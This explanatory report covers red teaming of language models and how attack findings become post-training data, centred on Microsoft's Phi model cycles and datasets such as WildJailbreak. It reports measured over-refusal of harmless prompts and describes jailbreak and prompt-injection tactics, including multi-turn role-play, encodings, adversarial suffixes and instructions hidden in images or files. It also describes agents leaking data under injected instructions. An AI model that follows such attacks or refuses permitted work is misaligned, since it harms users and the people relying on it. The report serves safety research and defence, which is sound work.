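# Red teams in language model development: how their findings become post-training data, and whether the gains last

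## What is a red team, and where does it enter the training of a language model?

A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail so that the people responsible for it learn its weaknesses before an attacker does. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to the US military, which ran Cold War simulations in the 1960s to anticipate Soviet threats. Computer security specialists adopted it, and AI developers borrowed it from them. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

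A red team for a language model may consist of employees, outside experts, crowdworkers or other models. Its members write inputs until the model produces something its developer does not want. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats, and notes that people in the field use the term without much clarity. Some red teaming ends in a report. In other cases, the developer turns the failures into data for the later part of the model's training.

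### Post-training, stage by stage

A language model's first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next piece of text. The resulting base model can continue text, but it has not yet been trained to answer and stop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, receives the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, and plant breeders' rights.

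Post-training teaches a model what to refuse, among other things. Lambert describes three methods: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training, and reinforcement learning (RL). To illustrate all three, suppose a user asks for a fake five-star review of a restaurant, and the developer wants the model to decline.

In SFT, the training example is the request with a good answer, perhaps a short refusal that offers to help with an honest review. The model learns to imitate that answer. In preference training, the example is the request with a better answer (the refusal) and a worse one (the fake review). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the pairs to train a separate preference model to score answers, then uses RL to train the language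 model to produce answers that score highly.

An RL example contains a request and a means of grading answers, but no answer. The model writes answers, the grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In the newest variety, the grader is a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this with the learned judge used in preference training. A program can rarely check whether a refusal was appropriate, so for safety the grader is usually another model.

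Most companies keep their post-training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate models from every stage of training *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The chat version was trained on about 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). WildJailbreak, a dataset built around attacks on chatbots, supplied 49,965 of the examples and 12,431 of the pairs, or roughly 2% and 8%. Attack data was therefore a small share of the total, and the model's weights were also changed by far more coding, tool-use and other data.

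*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the released 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers at different stages of training. On SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, the base model answered unsafely 39.0% of the time, and the chat version did so 3.0% of the time after SFT. The rate rose after DPO and fell only to 3.9% after RL. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the finished model's rate was 9.8%, about twice the 4.8% measured after SFT. The stages differ in both data and method, so these figures don't show which difference caused the changes. They do show that a developer who repairs a model at one stage has to test it again after the last.

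### Two kinds of attack, and one slippery number

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The user who wants the fake review might get it by asking the model to play a shameless publicist in a comedy. A prompt injection is an input, often hidden in a web page or file, that makes a model disobey the people it works for. A shop's chatbot might start recommending a competitor after reading a page where the competitor has planted a line of text.

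*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain forbidden content, and an injection by its method, which is to exploit the model's failure to tell trusted instructions from untrusted text. An injector's goal may be harmless in itself. For example, a shop's chatbot can be made to break the shop's rules without violating its safety training. Preventing jailbreaks therefore requires teaching the model which requests to refuse, while preventing injections requires teaching it whose instructions to follow.

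Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of targets, on which the attacker succeeds. This rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if one try works with probability p, at least one of K tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that gets through 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. They took the 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 sampled answers per request and the other had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, respectively.

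They also ran their own test, sending 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried each request 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Earlier researchers, using a different judge, had reported 31% for the same model with one try per request. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

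The rate also depends on the evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated evaluators to identical outputs. On the same 520 responses from Llama 3, the share of attacks counted as successful was 1.9% with one evaluator, 7.7% with another and 5.0% with a human annotator. The same two evaluators gave opposite results on whether Llama 3 was weaker or stronger than Llama 2, while the annotator, a single person, found little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement came from errors, such as one evaluator flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Some came from different definitions of harm. A model asked for fake news might produce a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and add that it is false. An evaluator that only checks for refusal phrases counts that as a successful attack. Of the 76 red-teaming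 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

These errors matter for any claim that retraining made a model safer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems on which attacks actually succeed half the time, and a judge that is right on 80% of the outputs of each. Because the judge makes different mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other. The same could happen when comparing a model before and after retraining, since the two versions may well phrase their refusals differently.

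### Measuring, releasing, repairing

Developers use red teams for different purposes, and a method that suits one can undermine another. To measure a model, they have to keep the attacks, the number of tries and the judge the same from one model to the next.

If the aim is to decide whether to release a model, the red team tests a release candidate, a version that the developer considers good enough for serious testing or release. A single serious failure may matter more than any failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that this kind of red-teaming works as an "existence proof" and doesn't need a rate. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes outside experts whose findings inform the company's evaluations and risk assessments.

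Red-team findings enter post-training when developers use them to repair the model. This requires many varied failures, each paired with the answer the model should have given. An attack becomes a poor test once the model has trained on it, so developers who want an honest test have to keep some attacks out of training. The choice of attacks also limits which failures a repair can fix. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets, and concluded that these practitioners tend to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user when they think about risk.

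### Where the loop came from

The cycle of attack and repair is older than ChatGPT. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, adapted it from work on secure programming to improve a classifier, a model that labels messages as offensive or safe. Crowdworkers wrote messages they found offensive but the classifier labeled safe. The researchers collected 1,000 of these, retrained the classifier on them, and had the crowdworkers try again, for three rounds. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6.

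As a control, the researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from people who weren't trying to fool a classifier, and trained a second classifier on those. On the attackers' messages, this classifier had an F1 score of 41.8, compared with 67.6 for the classifier trained on attacks. F1 combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Trying to fool the classifier had pushed the attackers toward subtler language. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of the ordinary offensive messages, but in 1.2% of those from the third round of attacks. Training on the attacks also lowered F1 from 83.3 to 78.0 on the Wikipedia comments that the original classifier had learned from.

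In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues moved from attacking classifiers to attacking a chatbot, and had a language model write the attacks instead of people. One copy of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, wrote questions, a chatbot built on Gopher answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Of the 100 phrases most associated with these replies, 37 did not occur in an earlier dataset of human attacks. When the researchers used RL to train the attacker for success, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but it kept exploiting one weakness, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible". The researchers called the repair of such failures "blue teaming" and suggested training attacker and target together, but did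 not try this themselves.

Later the same year, a team at Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). At every turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the attacker two chances per turn and produced the ranked pairs of answers that preference training needs. The team trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to train new chatbots through RLHF. Crowdworkers attacked those chatbots too, without knowing which model they faced.

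The dataset had gaps. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and a few workers filled in templates to finish tasks faster. In informal tests, Anthropic staff found that asking the model to play a malevolent character worked well, but the crowdworkers' data contained no such attacks.

### The loop today, and two doubts

Stripped down, the procedure that developers now follow, and that Microsoft called a break-fix cycle when it used it on its small Phi-3 models, goes like this:

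1. The developer trains a release candidate.
2. A red team attacks it and records what gets through.
3. People or models judge which results are real failures.
4. The developer writes or generates better answers and adds them to the data for SFT, preference training or RL.
5. The developer retrains the model and the red team attacks again, until the failures drop to a level that the developer accepts.

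There are two reasons to be wary of a falling failure rate at step 5. The first is that the model may have learned the particular attacks but not the principle behind them. Dinan and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2019. After three rounds, they let the crowdworkers reply within a conversation, so that a harmless-looking sentence could be cruel in context, and the workers' score went back up from 1.6 to 2.89. This was a hard test for a classifier that had learned from single messages, but real attackers don't have to stay within the format a developer trained on.

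The developer may also be evaluating its own work. It often picks the attackers, defines harm, supplies the judge and decides when to stop. The Anthropic experiment shows how this can go wrong even when everyone is candid. The RLHF chatbots became harder to attack as they grew larger according to the preference model's scores, but the attackers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with size. The same preference model had been used to train those chatbots, so high scores were to be expected. Readers know about the discrepancy only because Ganguli and colleagues published both measures. Ganguli and colleagues also observed that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong incentives against sharing what they find.

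## How does one cycle of attack and repair run?

In 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small language models, and published an unusually full account of how it had attacked and repaired them. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) covers Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a smartphone), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). A later version adds the Phi-3.5 models. These models are long out of date, but developers still work in much the same way.

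### Five stages, with a smaller loop inside

At the start of the cycle, the training team modified public safety datasets, for example by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write new answers. Once the red team had reported on a version of the model, the training team also built in-house datasets aimed at the risks in that report.

In the second stage, the team mixed the safety data with its ordinary post-training data and trained the model, using SFT and then DPO. In the third, it evaluated the results for safety and general quality, mostly with automated benchmarks, and picked a release candidate. In the fourth, Microsoft's AI Red Team attacked the candidate. In the fifth, the company used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify the remaining weaknesses, which determined what data to build next.

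The second and third stages also formed their own loop. Suppose the red team reports that the model will write a phishing email if the user spreads the request over several messages. The training team could respond with 500 new examples or 5,000, use them in SFT or as preference pairs, and mix them with more or less ordinary chat data. Each choice produces a different model. Microsoft's team trained several candidates on different data mixes, compared their scores, and gave the red team only a shortlist. It also decided whether to use an in-house dataset in SFT or DPO by checking where it worked better.

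Screening candidates on benchmarks first takes little effort and saves skilled attackers' time. But a data mix that gave better protection against unusual attacks and slightly worse benchmark scores might never have reached the red team. The final benchmark scores are also probably slightly too high, because the team used the same benchmarks to choose the model.

### How the red team attacked

Haider and colleagues call the AI Red Team independent, meaning that it worked separately from the people doing the safety training. Both groups were part of Microsoft, and members of both contributed to the report.

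The red team imitated two kinds of attacker. The "low-skilled adversary" was an ordinary chatbot user who simply asks for harmful content. The "intermediate adversary" actively tried to get around the model's training, using methods that anyone could find online. Each attacked in single messages and in longer conversations:

| | Single message | Conversation of five or eight turns |
|---|---|---|
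| Low-skilled adversary | Asks directly, in English, for harmful content | A GPT-4 "attacker bot" asks for harmful content over several turns |
| Intermediate adversary | Sends the same requests in common text encodings or with public jailbreaks | Human testers lead the model gradually toward a harmful request |

The intermediate attacker's single messages disguised the same requests the low-skilled attacker had made, so the testers could see what effect the disguise had. The conversations tested whether a model that refuses a blunt request will agree to the same thing in small steps.

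Microsoft chose these two characters to match the most common ways users might get harmful content out of a model. It did not include a character with expert skills, a large budget or an algorithm for optimising attacks. Prioritising common methods was sensible for a small model, but it limits what readers can conclude about determined attackers.

To test more broadly, the red team used PyRIT, an open-source tool that Microsoft had built for this work. PyRIT can write prompts, encode them, use an attacking model to hold whole conversations, and score the answers. Red-team members then checked the scores by hand and corrected errors. This check is one of the better features of the design, because Wan and colleagues showed how much automated judges disagree. The team also kept PyRIT separate from the software that produced the benchmark scores, so the two sets of results didn't come from a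 single tool.

The attackers looked for harmful content in areas including current events, phishing and cybersecurity, bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence. They took these categories from Microsoft's company-wide standard for responsible AI. The categories did not necessarily match those in the safety training data, so the red team could find failures that the training team hadn't thought to address. The red team ran the same tests on three models from other companies, Gemma-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 3, to see whether Phi-3 posed more risk than models people could already download.

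When Microsoft extended the Phi-3 family, the red team tested Phi-3.5-MoE in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The safety training had used only English. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, by red team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), reports that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks still carried over "surprisingly well" to the other languages. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that role-play spread over several turns remained a weakness.

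The transfer between languages appears uneven on the benchmarks. On XSafety, which has about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 87.8% of the prompts in Spanish but only 65.9% in Chinese. Mistral-Nemo, a rival model, showed a similar gap (85.3% and 70.6%), so part of the difference may come from the prompts or from GPT-4, which judged whether each response was a refusal.

### The 75% reduction

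After several rounds, Haider and colleagues ran a set of the red team's prompts on models with and without the safety training. The training reduced harmful content by 75% on average. They caution that the percentages in their chart are inflated because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers.

These prompts came from the same red team whose findings had shaped the training data. Haider and colleagues don't say whether the training team used any of these prompts, or close variants, as training examples, and they report no test on held-out attacks. The 75% therefore shows that the models had mostly stopped failing on attacks Microsoft already knew about. That was worth checking, because retraining can fail to fix even a known problem, but the result is much weaker evidence about attacks the red team hadn't tried.

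If the red team tested harm categories that the training data didn't cover, the results for those categories would have been a better test of whether the models had learned something more general. Haider and colleagues chart their results by category but don't identify which categories the training data covered.

The 75% also doesn't show that repeating the cycle helped. Haider and colleagues argue that it did, and that the repeated rounds dealt with many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. This is plausible, but the "before" models in their comparison had received no safety training, so the 75% combines the effects of the public datasets, the first repair and every later repair. Separating these effects would require the failure rate after each round, which Dinan and colleagues published for their classifier in 2019 but Haider and colleagues don't give. They also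 don't give the number of rounds, beyond "multiple" and "several", or the size of the safety datasets, so another developer couldn't estimate how much work a similar improvement would take.

Microsoft's separate *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) has a similar before-and-after chart, but only for Phi-3-mini under multi-turn attack. It also reports that the larger models, Phi-3-small, Phi-3-medium and Phi-3.5-MoE, went through the same red-teaming process with identical safety datasets and slightly more samples. Reusing the data saved effort, but it would miss any weakness that only a larger model has. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

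The benchmark scores give a rough measure of the improvement. Phi-2, Microsoft's previous small model, refused only 1.5% of the harmful prompts in the XSTest benchmark, so it can serve as a proxy for a model with little safety training. The three Phi-3 models refused 75% to 96.5% of those prompts, but they also refused 12% to 26% of the harmless ones. The difference was far smaller on Microsoft's own jailbreak benchmark, where GPT-4 plays the attacker over several turns. Phi-2 gave an answer with some degree of harm in 15.0% of cases, and the Phi-3 models did so in 10.7% to 12.3%, a relative reduction of 18% to 29%.

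On another of Microsoft's benchmarks, which prompts the model to generate harmful content, the rate of more serious failures fell from 2.9% to between 0.3% and 1.0%, which is closer to the 75% figure. Phi-2 differs from Phi-3 in more than its safety training, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of that training. But they suggest that the size of the gain depends heavily on the kind of attack, and that 75% is too high for at least some multi-turn jailbreaks.

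Haider and colleagues published the rival models' benchmark scores but not their results under the red team's attacks. Gemma scored 11.4% on the jailbreak benchmark and Llama 3 scored 13.0%, so Phi-3 was about as resistant as its competitors.

Microsoft made a cleaner comparison for Phi-3.5-Vision, a model that takes images as well as text. It tested versions with and without safety training on one internal benchmark and two public ones. On the internal benchmark, which runs from 0 to 10 where higher is safer, the trained version scored 8.16 and the untrained version about 7. These tests didn't consist of the red team's prompts, so they avoid the main problem with the 75% figure, but they still measure the combined effect of all the safety training.

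### What the red team has written about itself

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team. When it was set up in 2018, the team mostly looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. These included models like Phi-3 and whole applications, such as assistants that connect a model to a user's email and files.

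The red team looks for risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. For each finding, the red team records the system, the kind of user it was imitating, the method, the weakness that made the attack possible, and the harm that could result. This user need not be hostile; in one operation, the testers played people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one, to see how a chatbot responded. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user runs into it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it.

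The right repair depends on the cause of the failure, and many failures have nothing to do with post-training. One model that accepts images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when testers put the instructions in a picture. The red team attributed this to insufficient safety training, which more training data might fix. Testers also found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated software component, through which an attacker could reach internal resources. The product team fixed this, which retraining could not have done, by installing a secure version and isolating it from the network.

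Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that the team doesn't rely on benchmarks, because a benchmark measures harms that someone has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones. Nor does the team rely on the most sophisticated attacks, which use a model's internal calculations to optimise an input. These attacks take a lot of computation and usually need more access than a commercial system allows, and in the team's experience, simple methods often work just as well. Automation helps the team run more tests, but it still brings in specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where neither its own members nor a language model can reliably judge how dangerous an answer is.

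"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" makes more modest claims about break-fix cycles than the Phi-3 report does. It cites theoretical work implying that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Training can therefore make jailbreaks harder but can't rule them out, and the realistic aim is to make an attack take more resources than it is worth. The paper also warns that a repair can introduce new risks, and suggests that continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round of red teaming. This argument is reasonable, but the paper offers no new data for it. It contains lessons and case studies, without failure rates from before and after a repair.

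### The Phi-4 reports and after

Microsoft's accounts of its later models describe the process in less detail, though some give figures that the Phi-3 reports lack. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent two weeks attacking Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The team found that the model behaved much like the Phi-3 family and identified several risky behaviours, which the developers addressed with further rounds of safety training. The report doesn't name the behaviours or give failure rates before and after these rounds.

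The red team added a more technical attack this time. It used an algorithm to find strings of characters that, when attached to a request, made Phi-3-medium more likely to comply. Those strings didn't work on Phi-4, but the team didn't test Phi-4 against strings found by running the algorithm on Phi-4 itself, which an outsider could do once the model's weights were available.

The Phi-4 report gives more detail about training data. Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO, both of which included pairs from a category that combines safety data with examples teaching the model to admit ignorance. The first round used 3,000 of these pairs, about 1% of its total, and the second used 43,842, about 5%. Safety data alone must have made up a smaller share. The report doesn't give the number of pairs that came from red-team findings.

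On the internal jailbreak benchmark, Phi-4's failure rate was 7.3%, compared with 11.1% for Phi-3-medium, a model of the same size. Phi-4 did worse on the benchmark of requests for harmful content, with a failure rate of 3.6% compared with 1.0%. The scores listed for the older models largely match those Microsoft had published earlier with GPT-4 as the judge, while the Phi-4 report lists GPT-4o, so some of the difference in both comparisons could come from the change of judge.

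*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an outside review, credits this report with describing the results of red teaming but criticizes it for publishing no safety results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bullwinkel and colleagues had argued that a small model may know too little about such subjects to need testing. Even if they are right, a sentence explaining the decision would have helped readers.

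Phi-4-Mini and Phi-4-Multimodal followed in February 2025. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) calls the approach to text safety "almost identical" to the one for Phi-3. A separate in-house red team repeatedly examined Phi-4-Mini, and the developers built new datasets from the team's feedback. Microsoft's main change was to translate its safety data into the other main supported languages with a smaller OpenAI model and then check the translations.

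Microsoft tested these models on harmful requests with and without known jailbreaks attached. With the jailbreaks, Phi-4-Mini gave harmful answers 1.25% of the time, compared with 7.5% for Phi-3.5-mini. Without them, Phi-4-Mini's rate was 3.75%, so it gave fewer harmful answers when a jailbreak was attached. The developers suggest that the model had learned to detect jailbreaks and respond to them more cautiously. If so, the rate may be low partly because the model had learned to recognize well-known attacks, and it might not be as cautious with a new jailbreak that looked like an ordinary request.

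The red team's findings on Phi-4-Multimodal fit this reading. The model had also done well against known jailbreaks, with a rate of 2.25%, but the red team found it more likely to misbehave when an attacker manipulated the context or used persuasion. Persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian. The developers made the model's spoken safety data by running their text datasets through a speech synthesiser, and they acknowledge that they didn't train the model against audio-specific jailbreaks.

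Microsoft published less detail about Phi-4-reasoning, a version of Phi-4 released in April 2025 with further training to work through problems step by step. The safety evaluation in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) relies on automated tests and mentions no red team. It reports a "minor regression" from Phi-4 on the tests for jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of intellectual property, but doesn't give its size. The developers also warn that automated judges can misread long chains of reasoning, for instance by flagging a model that is only restating the problem. A red team may still have attacked the model. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the company's pre-release review and red-teaming efforts extended to every Phi model release.

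*Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) also has a brief safety section. Microsoft trained this model on public safety datasets and on internally generated examples of requests it should refuse, then ran automated red teaming on Azure, its cloud service. The section reports 1.4% for text and 4.5% for images on automated safety tests, presumably the share of answers that broke a policy. It doesn't describe any repairs based on what the attacks found, so the 2024 report is still the better source on how Microsoft turns failures into training data.

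Microsoft's newer and much larger model, MAI-Thinking-1, comes from a different part of the company, Microsoft AI. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes continuous red teaming during development to find and fix weaknesses before release. The developers used RL to train three specialist models, one for helpfulness and safety, one for science and mathematics, and one for coding, and then combined them. They also avoided training on the outputs of other companies' models, so they could not use the Phi-3 team's method of having GPT-4 rewrite the answers in its safety data. The report has about three pages on red teaming, with separate sections for internal and independent attackers, while the Phi-4 report had a single paragraph. Microsoft has also been recruiting attackers outside the company. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities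 on six continents.

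## How does a red-team finding become training data?

Microsoft has said that its red team's findings became training datasets, but it has said little about the steps in between. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) documents nearly all of those steps for its own system, which attacks a model, turns the successful attacks into training examples and retrains the model on them. GPT-4o chooses among the options during this process.

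The invented case of the fake restaurant review shows why the process needs so many steps. Suppose the chatbot refuses when asked directly for a fake review. A red-team member then asks for "sample text" for a review page, names a real restaurant and mentions that the page is about to go live. The chatbot writes the review. If the developer only adds this request to the training data with a refusal, the model might learn to refuse only that request, or to refuse every request for sample text.

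### Confirming the failure and naming it

The developer first has to check that the failure is real. A tester repeats the request, since a model that picks its words partly at random may comply once and then refuse ten times. Someone else reads the answer, because an obvious parody may need no repair. Zheng and colleagues keep an attack only if a judge model scores the answer 5, and they don't count missing answers or invalid judgments as successes. One judge may not be enough, given how much automated judges disagree. *CART* (2026), which describes a system that refines its attacks around the weaknesses it finds, recommends review by people or by several judges before any attack goes into training.

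The tester also grades and records the failure. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that does this automatically. Each record contains a severity level from "info" to "critical", a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the model complied, the request and answer, the attack method, and a link to the whole conversation. The link matters because a failure that took six messages to produce may not reappear if the training example contains only the last one.

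Someone then has to describe the general failure. For example, the chatbot might write fake testimonials about real businesses when the user presents the job as some other kind of task. That description is more useful than "the chatbot wrote a fake restaurant review", which is too narrow, or "the chatbot can be tricked", which is too broad to act on. The developer now knows to vary the business and the supposed task across the training examples, while in every example the testimonial is fake and the user plans to publish it as real.

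*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal scheme for failures by AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. It labels the rule the agent broke, the mistake it made, the resulting harm, and the source of the pressure, such as a user, a web page or another agent. An agent that emails salary data to an outsider may have obeyed an instruction hidden in a file or mixed up two addresses. These two failures cause the same harm but call for different training data.

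### Choosing a repair

Retraining suits the fake-review failure because the conversation contains everything the model needs to decide correctly. But if an agent can delete a customer's files without asking, a mandatory confirmation step is more dependable than training the agent to be careful.

The developer can also train a second model, called a filter or monitor, that reads requests, answers or planned actions and blocks the bad ones. Developers can update a monitor without changing how the main model behaves elsewhere, but the monitor costs money to run and makes its own mistakes. One such monitor, StepSafe, decides before each action whether the agent should continue, ask the user a question or stop. In tests on recorded tasks, the 4-billion-parameter version failed to intervene in time on 27.6% of the unsafe tasks and raised an alarm on 20% of the safe ones. These were among the best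 results for an openly available monitor, but a developer would still need to fix the agent itself.

*Safin-1.5* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a more drastic repair, removing the knowledge that an attacker wants. The developers trained a model to keep hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity in a separate set of components, then deleted those components from the public version. This substantially lowered scores in both subjects on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They then ran the ReSI process, training the full model but attacking and testing the public version. Removing knowledge wouldn't help with fake reviews, because writing one takes no more knowledge than writing an honest review.

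### Turning one failure into many prompts

Suppose the red team has confirmed twelve cases in which the chatbot wrote a fake testimonial, including a product rating and a patient's praise for a clinic. The developer writes five rewordings of each request and places every rewording in four settings: sample text for a website, a translation, a classroom exercise, and edits to a rough draft. This gives 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 prompts. The chatbot fails on only 30% of them.

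*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes how researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and other universities did something similar on a much larger scale to build the dataset WildJailbreak, which later supplied attack data for Olmo 3. They began with logs of real conversations, in which nobody had asked the users to attack the chatbot. From the conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, they kept nearly 17,000 prompts that drew harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as disguising a harmful request as humor. They then used GPT-4 to separate the plain request in every prompt from the tactics added to it. This yielded about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters.

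To create new attacks, the researchers picked two to seven tactics at random and had a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers discarded rewrites that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. A developer can use this method to train a model on combinations of tactics that no user has tried yet.

The random draw also wastes effort. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that WildTeaming doesn't use earlier successes to choose later combinations. Random selection suits a general-purpose dataset, but a developer repairing one weakness would want more prompts that resemble the successful ones.

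The plain, undisguised requests belong in the training data too. The WildTeaming researchers trained versions of Llama 2 7B on general data plus different parts of WildJailbreak, then measured how often attacks succeeded:

| Safety data used in training | New disguised attacks | Plain harmful requests (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% |
| Plain prompts only | 57.5% | 1.9% |
| Disguised prompts only | 2.5% | 20.8% |
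| Both | 1.7% | 3.1% |

A model trained only on disguised prompts still answered a fifth of the plain requests, and one trained only on plain prompts gained little protection against disguised ones. A developer who trained only on the red team's cleverest attacks, and tested only on similar ones, could miss the failures on plain requests.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, wanted prompts that didn't all come from an existing list of harmful requests. They had a language model invent requests from the viewpoint of different people, such as an engineer or a pharmacist. They tried the first batches on six small models and scored each prompt by how many answered unsafely. They trained another model, the verifier, to predict this score so they didn't have to run every later prompt on all six. Prompts with low predicted scores went back to the attacking model for rewriting. The 820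 prompts with a predicted score of 6 became the "Hard" set, and the 6,342 with a predicted score of 5 became the "Medium" set.

The verifier saves a lot of computation, but a prompt with a high predicted score may not make a particular model fail. A developer who wants to train on real failures still has to run the prompts on the model being fixed.

### Setting some attacks aside

Before training, the developer removes duplicates and reserves some prompts for testing. Zheng and colleagues remove exact duplicates, ignoring leading and trailing spaces, and exclude validation and test prompts from the training data. Exact matching doesn't catch rewordings, so it would leave all 240 fake-testimonial prompts in place. If the developer then chose test prompts at random, nearly every one would have a close variant in the training data.

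The developer in the example therefore withholds one entire setting, the edits to a rough draft, from training. This leaves 60 prompts for testing and 180 for training. The same twelve underlying requests appear in both groups, so the test can show whether the repair carries over to a new setting, but not to new kinds of testimonial. To test that, the developer would also have to withhold some of the twelve requests.

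In WildTeaming, the 2,000 held-out disguised attacks came from the same process as the training data. The 1.7% in the table is therefore good evidence about new attacks of that type and weaker evidence about other types.

### Adding harmless look-alikes

If the 180 harmful training prompts all look suspicious and all come with refusals, the model can do well in training by refusing anything that looks suspicious. The developer therefore writes a harmless look-alike for each one. For example, one look-alike asks for sample reviews of a made-up restaurant, for a test page that only the site's programmers will see, and the right answer is to write them. The more closely a harmless prompt resembles its harmful counterpart, the less the model can rely on superficial clues.

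*WildTeaming at Scale* tests this idea directly. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, contains harmful and harmless prompts, each in plain and disguised forms. The researchers trained one model on all four types and another on only the harmful types. The second model refused 54.4% of new harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, while the first refused 1.6%. Leaving out the harmless prompts only slightly improved safety against disguised attacks, which succeeded 0.2% of the time instead of 1.7%.

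An ordinary test of over-refusal would have missed most of this damage. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are direct questions that only sound dangerous, the two models refused 10.0% and 8.8%. The model trained only on harmful prompts had learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm, so its over-refusal appeared mainly on harmless prompts written in that style. To detect this, a developer has to test with harmless prompts that resemble the attacks in the training data.

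Gu and colleagues matched each pair more carefully. Their red team of language models produced 512 recordings of unsafe agent behavior, each with a harmless twin. The twins are identical up to the action that breaks a rule, where a single element changes, such as a permission or a recipient. For example, an agent might send the same report to an authorized colleague in one version and to an outsider in the other. A monitor that raises an alarm at a step the twins share will also interrupt the harmless task, so it has to assess the action where they differ.

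Of the red team's 512 pairs, 328 targeted mistakes the monitor had made on its training data, including missed violations and false alarms, and 184 filled gaps where the existing data had too few examples. This shifted the mix toward violations that ordinary recordings rarely contain. For example, the share of violations caused by something in the agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. A reviewing model checked each pair, and the researchers replayed the accepted recordings to make sure the labels were consistent. GPT-5.6 was the author, generator and reviewer, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three roles.

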